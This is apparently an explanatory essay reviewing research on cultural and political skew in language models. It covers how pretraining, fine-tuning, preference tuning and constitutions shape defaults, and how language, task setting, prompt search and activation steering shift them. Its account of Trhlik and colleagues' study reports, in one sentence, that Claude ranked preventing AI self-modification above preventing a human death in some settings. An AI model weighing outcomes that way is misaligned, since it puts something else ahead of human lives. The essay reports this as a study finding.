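Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether language ability and cultural alignment improve together. They used three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. They asked each model, in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, to imagine surveying a group of people about a topic such as abortion. They compared the share of imagined respondents in favour with the share of real respondents in favour in the World Values Survey and its European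 counterpart.

Gemma models with better language scores matched the surveys more closely in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, this held only in English. Their language scores had no clear relationship with survey match in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the higher-scoring models matched less well. Five of the six models gave answers closer to American opinion than to local opinion in Dutch, three did so in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

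The researchers suggest that language ability helps up to a threshold, after which other things matter more, but this is only a conjecture because they had just three models per family. They also found that how consistently a model answered a repeated question predicted its match with the surveys better than its language ability did. Some of the poor alignment may therefore come from erratic answers rather than a steady lean towards another country. Even the best matches were modest, with correlations of about 0.4, where 1 would mean that the model ranked the topics by support exactly as the survey did.

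### Missing knowledge and outweighed knowledge

In the three-culture example, the model has learned correctly that 20% of people in Z would recommend the job, but Z's weight is only 0.05. Suppose a second model was trained on so little text from Z that it substitutes X's opinions and puts the figure at 85%. Its default is about 81%, close to the first model's 77.5%. But when a user says they are from Z, the first model recommends the job 20% of the time and the second 85%.

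Naming the culture in a question can therefore show whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but other knowledge outweighs it. GPT-4o gave the right colour in the pumpkin example from the first section once the question mentioned Japan, so its knowledge had been outweighed.

Researchers can also look for such knowledge inside a model. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to identify some property of the text from these numbers.

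*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tested 18 open models on 27 mythological roles in ten traditions. It used mythology because many traditions have a figure for the same role, such as a sun god. The models read a figure's name and role without the name of the tradition. Probes applied to the models' activations identified the tradition with an average accuracy of 79%, compared with 10% for guessing and 60% for a classifier that used only the spelling of the name. But when asked to name the figure for a given tradition and role, the models were right only 26% of the time, or 67% when given the ten traditions' figures as options.

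The researchers conclude that the models distinguish between cultures internally but lose the distinction when they generate an answer. But some of the gap arises because the probe and the multiple-choice test both supply the name, and recognising a name is easier than recalling it. A low weight on Finland can't explain the failures on Finnish figures, since the question mentioned Finnish mythology.

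The errors also tended to vary. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its wrong answers shared a first word only 1.1% of the time. If models were substituting Greek mythology for the others, the same Greek names should keep appearing. Roman mythology does fit that pattern. In the multiple-choice test, 49% of the errors on Roman figures were the Greek equivalent, compared with the 11% expected from random errors.

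The language of the question also affected recall. The models recalled Greek and Egyptian names better when asked in English, but Chinese and Finnish names slightly better when asked in Chinese or Finnish. Accepting a correct answer in either language raised the success rate by 8 percentage points over the better single language, so some of the knowledge was evidently present but hard to retrieve in one of the two languages.

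Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, found signs of both problems in three small models. Their method, Culturescope, takes the activations behind a model's answer to a question about everyday life in some culture and inserts them into a second prompt, which makes the model list related cultural items. Adding these items to the original question raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 48.5% to 54.6%, and the other two models improved by less. The models therefore contained relevant knowledge that they had not used.

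The team also wrote multiple-choice questions whose wrong options were the right answers for other countries. One wrong option always came from a culture with plenty of text, such as the United States or China. Across all 14 cultures, the models chose this option slightly more often than each of the other wrong ones (18–20% against 16–18%). Accuracy was lower for Ethiopia, northern Nigeria, Assam and Azerbaijan, but two of the three models showed no clear preference among the wrong options there.

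Yu and colleagues think this happens because the models have too little knowledge of these places for a dominant culture to distort, not because the models are fair. They suggest that improving the answers may depend on adding knowledge as well as reducing bias.

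## What does alignment tuning add?

The LocQA results suggest that alignment tuning makes models more likely to assume an American setting. Developers tune models on example answers, people's preferences between answers, and written principles, and many combine all three.

### Example answers

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights much as pretraining does, but it aims to make good replies to sample requests more probable. If most of the example replies to career questions encourage independence, the model learns to encourage independence as well as to follow the format.

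In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' stances changed during tuning. They tuned four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved copies along the way and asked each copy 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the replies as supportive, neutral or opposed. The tuning used two sets of examples. In WildChat, which contains real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, about 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. In Alpaca, which is synthetic, 67% were supportive.

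Tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral replies on immigration by 38 percentage points, and that share nearly peaked within the first tenth of training. Tuning on Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive replies by 15 points. The makers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions on immigration.

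Training one model on another's answers can pass on the other model's value preferences, even when the answers have nothing to do with values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained "teacher" models to side with one of two groups, such as Democrats or Republicans. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from a test of mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, and the team tuned smaller "student" models on those answers. Students of opposite teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers. This held in every combination tested, including when the teacher and student came from different companies. A developer who uses another model's answers to teach arithmetic may therefore also pass on some of that model's values.

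### Preferences and the tuning formula

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts with two replies to the same request. A rater picks the better one, and the developer trains a separate reward model to give each reply a score, *r*, that predicts such choices. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

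*P*(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%.

The algorithm then adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model it started with. The size of the penalty depends on a setting called β. At the best trade-off, *r* − β ln(π/π<sub>0</sub>) must be the same for every reply, where π is a reply's probability in the tuned model and π<sub>0</sub> its probability in the starting model. If it were higher for one reply than for another, moving a little probability to that reply would improve the total. Solving for π gives the standard result:

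π(*y* | *x*) = π<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the reply and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tuned model's probability of giving a reply is proportional to the base model's probability times exp(reward/β). The starting model has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that needs no separate reward model, relies on the same equation.

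When we compare two replies, *Z* cancels out:

π(A) / π(B) = π<sub>0</sub>(A) / π<sub>0</sub>(B) × exp((*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) / β)

Suppose the base model is evenly split between advising the user to take the job abroad (A) and advising them to stay (B). With a reward gap of 1 in favour of A and β = 0.25, the odds become e<sup>4</sup> (about 55) to 1, so the tuned model recommends taking the job 98% of the time. If the base model already recommends it 77.5% of the time, as in the three-culture example, the tuned model does so 99.5% of the time. With the same 77.5% starting point but a reward gap of 1 in favour of staying, the figure falls to about 6%.

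The formula describes the optimum of training, but real training may stop before reaching it. When Bhatia and colleagues used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, a smaller β allowed larger changes, as the formula predicts. With DPO, they report the opposite, perhaps because those runs ended well before the optimum.

If two stances earn equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1 and the odds don't change. The team found roughly this with two widely used preference datasets, in which the preferred and rejected replies differed mostly in style, length and tone. Further training on them usually changed the models' stances little. But support for climate action rose by 20 points with PPO and by 27 with another method, SimPO. The team also built pairs of replies that took opposite stances. Training on these with DPO greatly strengthened a stance the model already favoured, but moved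 the model only part of the way towards one it didn't.

### Why pooling raters favours the majority

A standard reward model gives each reply one score, regardless of who rated it or who will read it. If 60% of raters prefer the advice to take the job, the reward gap that fits their choices is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Substituting this gap into the formula shows that tuning multiplies the base model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. The following table shows how often the tuned model gives the majority's answer if the base model is evenly split.

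| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 73% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split, and at any smaller value it favours the majority's answer more than the raters did. The 40% who would advise staying may come from a country where most people agree with them, but the reward model can't represent that and treats their choices as random variation around one common scale. The mix of raters a company recruits can therefore decide which answer becomes the default.

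Liu and colleagues measured a similar effect directly. They chose survey questions on which two American groups' most common answers differed, and built sets of training data in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They tuned three base models on each set, using fine-tuning on examples alone or followed by DPO, reinforcement learning or both. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models' agreement with the group that had the larger share of the data exceeded that share by about 12 points on average, so a 70% share would typically produce about 82% agreement. On questions that the training data did not cover, the models still favoured that group, but usually by less than the data did.

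The exaggeration also appeared after fine-tuning on examples alone, so pooled rewards are not the only cause. Training sequences that ended with reinforcement learning produced the least exaggeration. Training models to write out their reasoning before answering removed most of the exaggeration, although the models still sided with whichever group was larger.

### Written principles

In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method that replaces some human ratings with a list of written principles. The model drafts a reply, criticises it against a principle and revises it, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the developer trains the reward model on these choices. The formula is the same as before, but the rewards now depend on the principles and on how a model interprets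 them.

People can read and debate a written list of principles, which they can't do with thousands of raters' unexplained choices. But Pourdavood (2026) argues in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that when the writers belong to the culture that already dominates the training text, the principles reinforce the model's skew toward that culture. Even an experiment that invited the public to draft a constitution drew all of its roughly 1,000 participants from the United States.

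Pourdavood gave Claude Sonnet 4 55 questions from the World Values Survey, chosen because countries differ most on them. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Libya last, at 0.28. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02.

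The study's claim that "no human population holds" these positions overstates the result. Many individuals answer 10, and a model that gives the same answer every time can easily fall outside the range of national averages.

Pourdavood also rewrote the survey questions as requests for advice. Adding "I'm writing to you from [country]", with one of 12 countries, did not change the position implied by the advice in three-quarters of the comparisons with survey data. The average shift was negligible. Removing the system prompt made Claude refuse more survey questions but barely changed the answers it did give, so the values appear to come from training.

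Whether they come from the constitution is much less certain. Pourdavood suggests that raters pull a model towards their average view, whereas a principle such as "choose the response that is least discriminatory" pushes it to the end of the scale. But the tuning formula shows that pooled ratings can also turn a modest majority into a near-certain answer. And in Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, GPT-4o scored much higher on self-expression than a later Claude model. Pourdavood acknowledges that the study can't separate the effects of the constitution, the raters and the pretraining text. A researcher would need versions of the same model tuned with different constitutions to do that.

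### Favouring countries before and after tuning

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base models with their tuned versions. They tested seven pairs, three from Western companies (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) and four from Chinese ones (Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4). Each model read short accounts of disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and that country shoots it down, killing the crew. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably.

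The researchers filled in 79 scenarios with the names of 28 pairs of countries, varied which country was the aggressor, swapped the order of the names and ran the test in English, French and Chinese. They based their main results on the 31 scenarios in which the model usually chose a different country when the question changed, as it should if it has a real preference.

They measured preferences in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Zero means the model is evenly split, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of China, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The Chinese companies' models scored as follows in English.

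| Model | Base version | Chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven families therefore moved towards their maker's side, where "side" means only for or against China. Yi was the exception. Mistral is a French company, but its chat model was unfavourable to France in English (−1.46) and favourable only in French (+0.45). Chinese prompts moved five of the seven chat models further towards China. The base models also shifted, however, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.66).

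The paper describes Qwen's change as an 18-fold shift in odds, which doesn't match its own figures. A rise of 3.06 in log-odds multiplies the odds by e<sup>3.06</sup>, or about 21. The number 18 is the chat model's final odds in favour of China, e<sup>2.91</sup>.

Qwen's preference shrank but remained when it was instructed to answer as neutrally as possible. It also appeared with invented countries, where Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" and rated the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. But when Qwen had to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, its log-odds fell to +0.84 and its choices split almost evenly, so a user who asked for an explanation might never notice the preference.

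The wider claim is less secure. If each family had moved in a random direction, a result at least as one-sided as six out of seven would occur one time in eight (*p* = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of the changes gives *p* = 0.032, but Qwen is the only Chinese model that ended up clearly in favour of China. All the models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

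The base models weren't entirely neutral either. Leaving aside GLM, whose base version may already have had some instruction training, their scores ranged from −0.15 to −0.73, and −0.73 means odds of about two to one against China. Base models may also have leanings that a multiple-choice test can't detect. Mistral's base model gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 0.04%. When Liu and colleagues tested three other base models on survey questions, the models chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time, so the team declined to interpret their answers as values. Bladon and Bent cancelled out the effect of position by swapping the order of the options, but a base model whose answers depended little on the options' content would still score close to zero. Bladon and Bent accept that they can't rule out hidden leanings.

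Their results also don't show whether Alibaba intended the change. Under the tuning formula, a reward gap of about 0.77 at β = 0.25 would produce the whole change, and that gap arises if only 68% of raters prefer the pro-China answer. Alibaba may have used quite different settings, but the calculation shows that a large shift doesn't require a deliberate policy.

### Which places a model chooses as examples

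Cultural skew can also appear in free text. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 open questions about culture, such as what values shape family life, and translated them into 24 languages, for a total of 31,680. They instructed eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, to choose the place themselves, and used another model to identify the countries in the answers.

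Depending on the model, between 43% and 78% of answers named a country where the language of the question is official. Among the other countries, Japan and the United States came up repeatedly. The paper reports in one place that six models mentioned Japan most, and in another that five did. Its published counts support five. Two other models mentioned the United States most, and Gemini mentioned each country 1,493 times.

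To find out when the pattern arises, the researchers compared base and tuned versions of several open models, in English only. The OLMo models were the most informative because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also publishes versions from the middle of tuning. The largest change came during supervised fine-tuning, when mentions became concentrated on the United States and Japan. Later training reversed little of this.

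The team measured how evenly each model spread its mentions across countries, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. For the smaller OLMo-2 model, evenness fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after fine-tuning and was 0.64 at the end of tuning. Meanwhile, the number of countries it mentioned rose from 102 to 158, but most of them received a very small share of the mentions. Falls in evenness were common, but one Gemma model rose slightly from 0.70 to 0.71, which contradicts the paper's claim that the fall was universal.

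The base models' answers already mentioned the United States and Japan often. Tuning may therefore have strengthened preferences already in the pretraining text, much as a small β exaggerates an existing majority. The comparison is less exact because base models aren't trained to follow an instruction to choose a place. A model that picks Japan to illustrate family values also doesn't necessarily give advice about aging parents that reflects Japanese values.

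### How much culture the tuning data contain

Tuning could also narrow a model's range because the tuning data contain little about culture. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets as containing cultural content or not. They used one popular public dataset to represent each stage of training.

| Stage | Dataset | Samples with cultural content |
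|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | CulturaX | 65% |
| Instruction data | Dolci Instruct | 12% |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Reasoning data | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

The paper describes a consistent decline, but the share rises from 12% to 18% between instruction and preference data. The drop from pretraining is also hard to measure precisely. The researchers sampled 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each of many other languages, which gives small languages far more weight than they have in the full dataset. They labelled whole documents from the pretraining text but only the prompts from the tuning data. Human annotators also often disagreed about what counted as cultural.

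Much of the fall in cultural content reflects subject matter. Mathematics makes up about 42% of the instruction sample and 89% of the reasoning sample, and a problem about prime numbers doesn't favour any country. A low share of cultural content is therefore not a bias in itself, and a dataset with a high share could still draw almost all of it from one region. Cultural content makes up 68% of the Aya instruction dataset, which volunteers from many language communities wrote, so a low share isn't inevitable in tuning data.

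A few tuning examples about a value could have a large influence. If a developer tunes a model on a million examples and only 200 concern family duty, the views of whoever wrote those 200 could set the default for every user. Long training on mathematics and code might also weaken cultural knowledge from pretraining, but Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much models forget this way.

### Is the data or the tuning the main source?

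The case for pretraining data is strongest in politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples of the training text for three families of open models and compared the text's positions on eight issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' answers. The two correlated strongly (0.88), and most base models already matched the data before any tuning. The study covered only eight issues, and a correlation doesn't prove that the text caused the answers. But a causal link is plausible, because Feng and colleagues shifted two early models' opinions by training them on extra partisan text.

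The same study also found a stronger left lean in tuning data than in pretraining data. In the pretraining datasets, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. In OLMo 3's tuning data, the ratio was 6.3 to 1 for the example answers and 4.5 to 1 for the preference pairs. If tuning exaggerates the majority view in its data, as it did in the experiments with mixed opinions, a base model that leans slightly left would lean further left afterwards.

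Bladon and Bent present "the humans" and "the data" as alternatives, but example answers and ratings are data too. Their results, the OLMo comparison and *Value Drifts* support the claim that a lean often becomes much clearer after pretraining. Fine-tuning on example answers seems to cause a large part of that change.

Taking logarithms of the tuning formula shows how the two influences combine:

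ln(tuned odds) = ln(base odds) + (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) / β

In the three-culture example, the odds of advice to take the job are 77.5 to 22.5 in the training text, or 1.24 in log-odds. At β = 0.25, a reward gap of 0.31 in favour of taking the job adds another 1.24, and the gap would be that large if about 58% of raters preferred that advice. A slight majority among raters can therefore shift the odds as much as a heavy skew in the corpus. But if the raters only compare polite replies that both recommend the job, the reward gap between recommending it and not recommending it may be close to zero, and the lean from pretraining remains.

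The effect of alignment tuning probably varies by topic. Tuning is likely to matter more where the ratings, example answers or principles it uses clearly support one position, as they often do on gender equality. On questions that tuning barely covers, the model's default answer probably depends mostly on the pretraining text. That text also limits what tuning can do. For example, raising the probability of Ethiopian views on family duty doesn't help much if the model has barely encountered any.

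A decisive experiment would vary both pretraining and alignment tuning. *Value Drifts* did half of this by tuning the same base models on different examples, which produced different stances. The other half, pretraining several models on data from different mixtures of cultures and then tuning them all identically, would be far more expensive.

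## How do instructions, language and setting change the answer?

Training gives a model its tendencies, but the text it receives during use affects which of them appear in an answer. That text includes instructions, often from several parties who want different things.

### Who has the final say

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. Rules that nobody can override come first, then OpenAI's other rules, then the instructions of the company that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Guidelines come last, and even a hint in the conversation can override them. A web page or attached document has no authority of its own, so the model should treat any instructions in it as information.

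Anthropic's constitution gives the most weight to instructions from Anthropic, then the operator (the company deploying Claude), then the user, roughly in that order. An operator can restrict what Claude does or change its manner, but can't turn it against users' basic interests.

Suppose a relocation agency's system prompt tells the model to be encouraging about moves overseas, and a user writes that their parents' health comes first. The agency outranks the user in both documents, but the model can follow both instructions by being warm about life abroad and still advising this user to wait. If the agency told the model to recommend moving in every case, the two would conflict, and under Anthropic's document Claude should not obey the agency at the user's expense.

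When neither the company nor the user has stated a priority, both documents rely on general defaults. For public controversies, the default is balance. OpenAI wants an objective point of view that describes the main positions fairly, and Anthropic wants Claude not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. But the user with a job offer is asking about their own life, and neither document ranks a career against family duty. The order of authority only settles whose stated priorities count, so when nobody has stated any, the model's priorities come from its training.

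A system prompt that states no priorities seems to change the answers little. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) asked ten models each survey question 12 times, half the time with an empty system prompt and half with "you are a helpful assistant", and also varied the temperature. On average, 87% of a model's answers to a question still matched its most common answer.

### How a short answer forces a ranking

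Some instructions that don't mention values still affect the value judgements a model makes. In the first section's calculation, taking the job made sense only if a unit of career counted for more than two-thirds as much as a unit of family. In a long reply, the model can state that condition and let the user decide whether it holds. The instruction "Give one recommendation" rules that out, so the model has to decide for itself how much career counts relative to family.

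If 55% of users have a ratio above two-thirds, a recommendation to go contradicts the values of the other 45%. The conditional reply would have served both groups.

The instruction "Be brief" has a weaker effect. A 30-word reply can mention both options but has little room for the reasons behind each, and the reader is less likely to consider a reason the model leaves out. A company might limit reply length to save money or to fit a phone screen, without realising that this makes the advice more one-sided.

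Survey studies of models also depend on pressing the model for an answer. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn ended their prompts by asking for a number with no explanation. When the prompt specified no point of view, GPT-4 gave a usable number only 55% of the time. The figure rose to 82% when the prompt told it not to repeat that it was an AI and to reply as a person from a particular country. Without those instructions, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes said it was not at all important because an AI doesn't need any. Such studies therefore partly measure how the model responds to being pressed for an answer.

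### Changing the language or naming a culture

A user can signal a culture by naming it or by writing in its language. To compare the two, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn translated 63 items from the World Values Survey and another values questionnaire into 11 languages, each paired with one country. Some prompts used the local language and asked for the perspective of "a human". Others asked for the perspective of, say, a Turkish person, either in Turkish or in English. They collected 332,640 responses in late 2024 and April 2025 from models that are now old.

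The following table compares the models' answers with each country's survey averages on the 23 World Values Survey questions that varied enough to be useful.

| Country | Local language only | Culture named, local language | Culture named, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Germany | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Japan | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
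| China | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Brazil | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Iran | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Turkey | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Russia | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Naming the culture raised the average match with local opinion more than using the local language alone did. Doing both was barely better than naming the culture in English. This broadly agrees with what Tao and colleagues found when they named countries. Switching language changed the answers about as much as naming a culture did, but often not toward the views of the people who speak that language. For example, answers to Russian prompts matched Russian opinion slightly less well than answers to prompts in the other languages did.

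Neither method stopped the models' answers from leaning towards those of the four countries at the top of the table. When the researchers asked in English for an Indian person's perspective, the models' answers correlated at 0.20 with India's and 0.72 with those of the United States. Only prompts for an Arab perspective consistently weakened this tendency, and even then the match with Egypt was moderate.

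Japan's survey averages on these questions resemble those of the other three countries, though it looks out of place among them. The models may therefore have been close to one shared pattern rather than to four separate cultures. The study compared only 11 countries, so it also can't show that these four are the closest to the models worldwide.

The pull was especially clear on moral questions. National averages on whether homosexuality is justifiable differ greatly, but the models rated it highly justifiable in most settings. On most other topics, they gave fairly neutral answers. Models from Chinese and European companies showed much the same pattern as the American ones.

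When a prompt does shift a model's answers, the result can be a caricature. Gemini, replying as a Dutch person about the ideal job, described leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories. Llama, replying as a Russian, several times addressed the researchers as "Comrade". A model's survey score can improve even when its answers rely on stereotypes.

### Political positions in three languages

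Language also affects how a model scores on political tests. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri gave five models the 62-statement Political Compass test in English, Spanish and French. It gives an economic score, where lower means further left, and a social score, where lower means more libertarian. The models answered each statement in a separate conversation, and the researchers averaged four runs.

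The three OpenAI models show how an audit in one language can miss a change in another.

| Model | Economic, English | Economic, French | Social, English | Social, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −0.87 | −3.87 | +0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −6.62 | −5.28 | −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −7.43 | −6.09 | −6.92 |

From one version to the next, the economic score barely changed in English but moved more than six points to the left in French. Someone who tested only in English would have concluded that the newer models leaned the same way economically as the old one, even though French speakers were getting noticeably different answers.

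Language also changed how the models ranked. Four or five of the ten pairs of models reversed their English order, depending on the language and the axis. On the economic axis in Spanish, all four reversals involved Mistral Large, which was the least left-wing of the five models in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. Some other reversals mean little because the models had nearly equal scores.

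A translated statement can differ subtly from the original, so the researchers repeated the test with fresh machine translations and with reworded versions in all three languages. GPT-5.2 remained 1.6 to 3.1 points further left economically in French than in English each time. Other results were less consistent. For example, GPT-3.5's economic score was 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English with the official wording, but the difference vanished with the reworded statements. A second political test also showed differences between languages, though often for different models and in different directions.

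The evidence therefore supports the general finding better than any claim about how a particular language affects a model. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that used statements from voting-advice websites in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' own results, all five models were on the economic left in every language. The choice of language seems to affect the strength of a lean more than its direction, although there are exceptions, such as the Mistral chat model that favoured France only in French.

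### The task around the question

People often want a model to make a choice as part of a larger task, such as writing an article. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task affects the choice. They asked five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between two options at a time while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth setting, which they called neutral, the prompt contained only the question. The models could reason briefly before choosing, and each pair appeared in both orders. The whole study collected more than 1.2 million choices.

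One experiment compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has better "vibes", which has more beautiful people and which is more democratic. For each model and trait, the team tested every pair of settings for a difference in the choices, and found a statistically significant one in 37% of 300 comparisons. They then reran the test on Llama-3.3-70B with other changes to the prompt:

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
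|---|---|
| Task setting | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording of the question | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

At the team's threshold, about 5% of comparisons would show a significant difference by chance alone, so temperature had no detectable effect. The contrast is clear, but it comes from a single model, which the team chose because it was the open model most sensitive to setting. Claude was even more sensitive, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons.

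Relative to their own averages, all five models ranked countries of the Global South higher when writing a video blog and countries of the Global North higher in the neutral setting. Audits that use a bare question may therefore find more favouritism towards rich countries than users encounter in other tasks.

A second experiment used 50 outcomes, including sums of money, a cure for Alzheimer's disease and one death averted in each of seven world regions. The team used the choices to estimate a score for each outcome, with "no change" fixed at zero. If one outcome scores 4 and another scores 2, the first is worth two of the second.

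The order of the outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the rates of exchange were much less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Random error accounts for some of that gap, but the changes in rank passed tests that allow for such error. In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog and for none in the other three settings.

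The study didn't include dilemmas like the job abroad, but it found the largest shifts on matters with the least objective basis, and there is little objective basis for weighing a career against one's parents. Someone who asks for a video script about moving overseas could well get a different verdict from someone who asks for an essay on the same subject. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the setting changes the model's own ranking or its prediction of what readers of a Reddit post expect, but the effect is the same for someone who reads only the result.

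### Searching for a better prompt

If wording can shift a default, software can search for wording that shifts it in a chosen direction. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, did this with the ten questions of the Inglehart–Welzel map. One model generates instructions, and the target model answers the questions as a citizen of various countries under each instruction. The software then keeps the instruction that places the answers closest, on average, to the countries' real positions. The team tested the selected instructions on countries not used in the search.

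The table gives the average distance for five open models. The last column shows results from the most successful of four search set-ups. In that set-up, the large model GPT-OSS 120B proposed the instructions.

| Model | No country named | "You are a citizen of X" | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
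| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

For Llama 3.3, the simple handwritten instruction worked better than every automated version. The automated search gave less consistent results when a very small model proposed the instructions. The match improved most for countries far from the models' default. With GPT-OSS 120B, the distance fell by 4.29 for Jordan and 0.14 for the United States. An instruction that improved the average match could still worsen it for particular countries.

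The search also optimised for the same ten questions that the team used to judge the result, although the countries in the final test were new. A prompt that places a model near Jordan on the map might not improve its advice about aging parents, and Eren and colleagues say that open-ended tasks need separate tests.

### Steering the activations

Someone with access to a model's internals can change its answers without changing the prompt. In the simplest form of activation steering, a researcher records the activations for texts that express a value and for texts that express its opposite, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. This gives a direction, *v*. While the model writes, software adds a multiple of it to the activations *h* at some layer:

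*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the push. To make the job advice more family-minded, a researcher might derive *v* from passages that put parents first and passages that put independence first.

A suitable test has to do more than ask the model what it values. Dang and Masud (2026), in *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, point out that survey questions often produce refusals or neutral replies. They instead use 300 everyday dilemmas and measure the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) extends steering to both axes of the cultural map, and warns that answers to a cultural prompt may show only that the model complies with instructions. That objection partly applies to steering too, because strong enough steering also imposes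 an answer from outside.

Steering has had some success. Veselovsky and colleagues, who ran the pumpkin experiment, found that a steering direction for local knowledge derived from one language also worked in other languages and on other culture-related tasks. But answers that were more accurate for a place were also less varied, so for family advice, steering could replace one uniform answer with another.

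Steering a model towards one value can also have unexpected effects on others. People who care strongly about one value tend to care more about related values and less about opposing ones. *Steering Geometry* (2026) tested whether steering preserves these relationships. With some methods, the pattern of effects correlated with the human pattern by up to 0.51. With others, the correlation was near zero even though they produced the target value about as well, so a developer who checked only the target would not notice the difference. Instruction-tuned models also reproduced the human pattern less well, which suggests that tuning may make values harder to adjust coherently.

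### Does a model with movable answers have a default?

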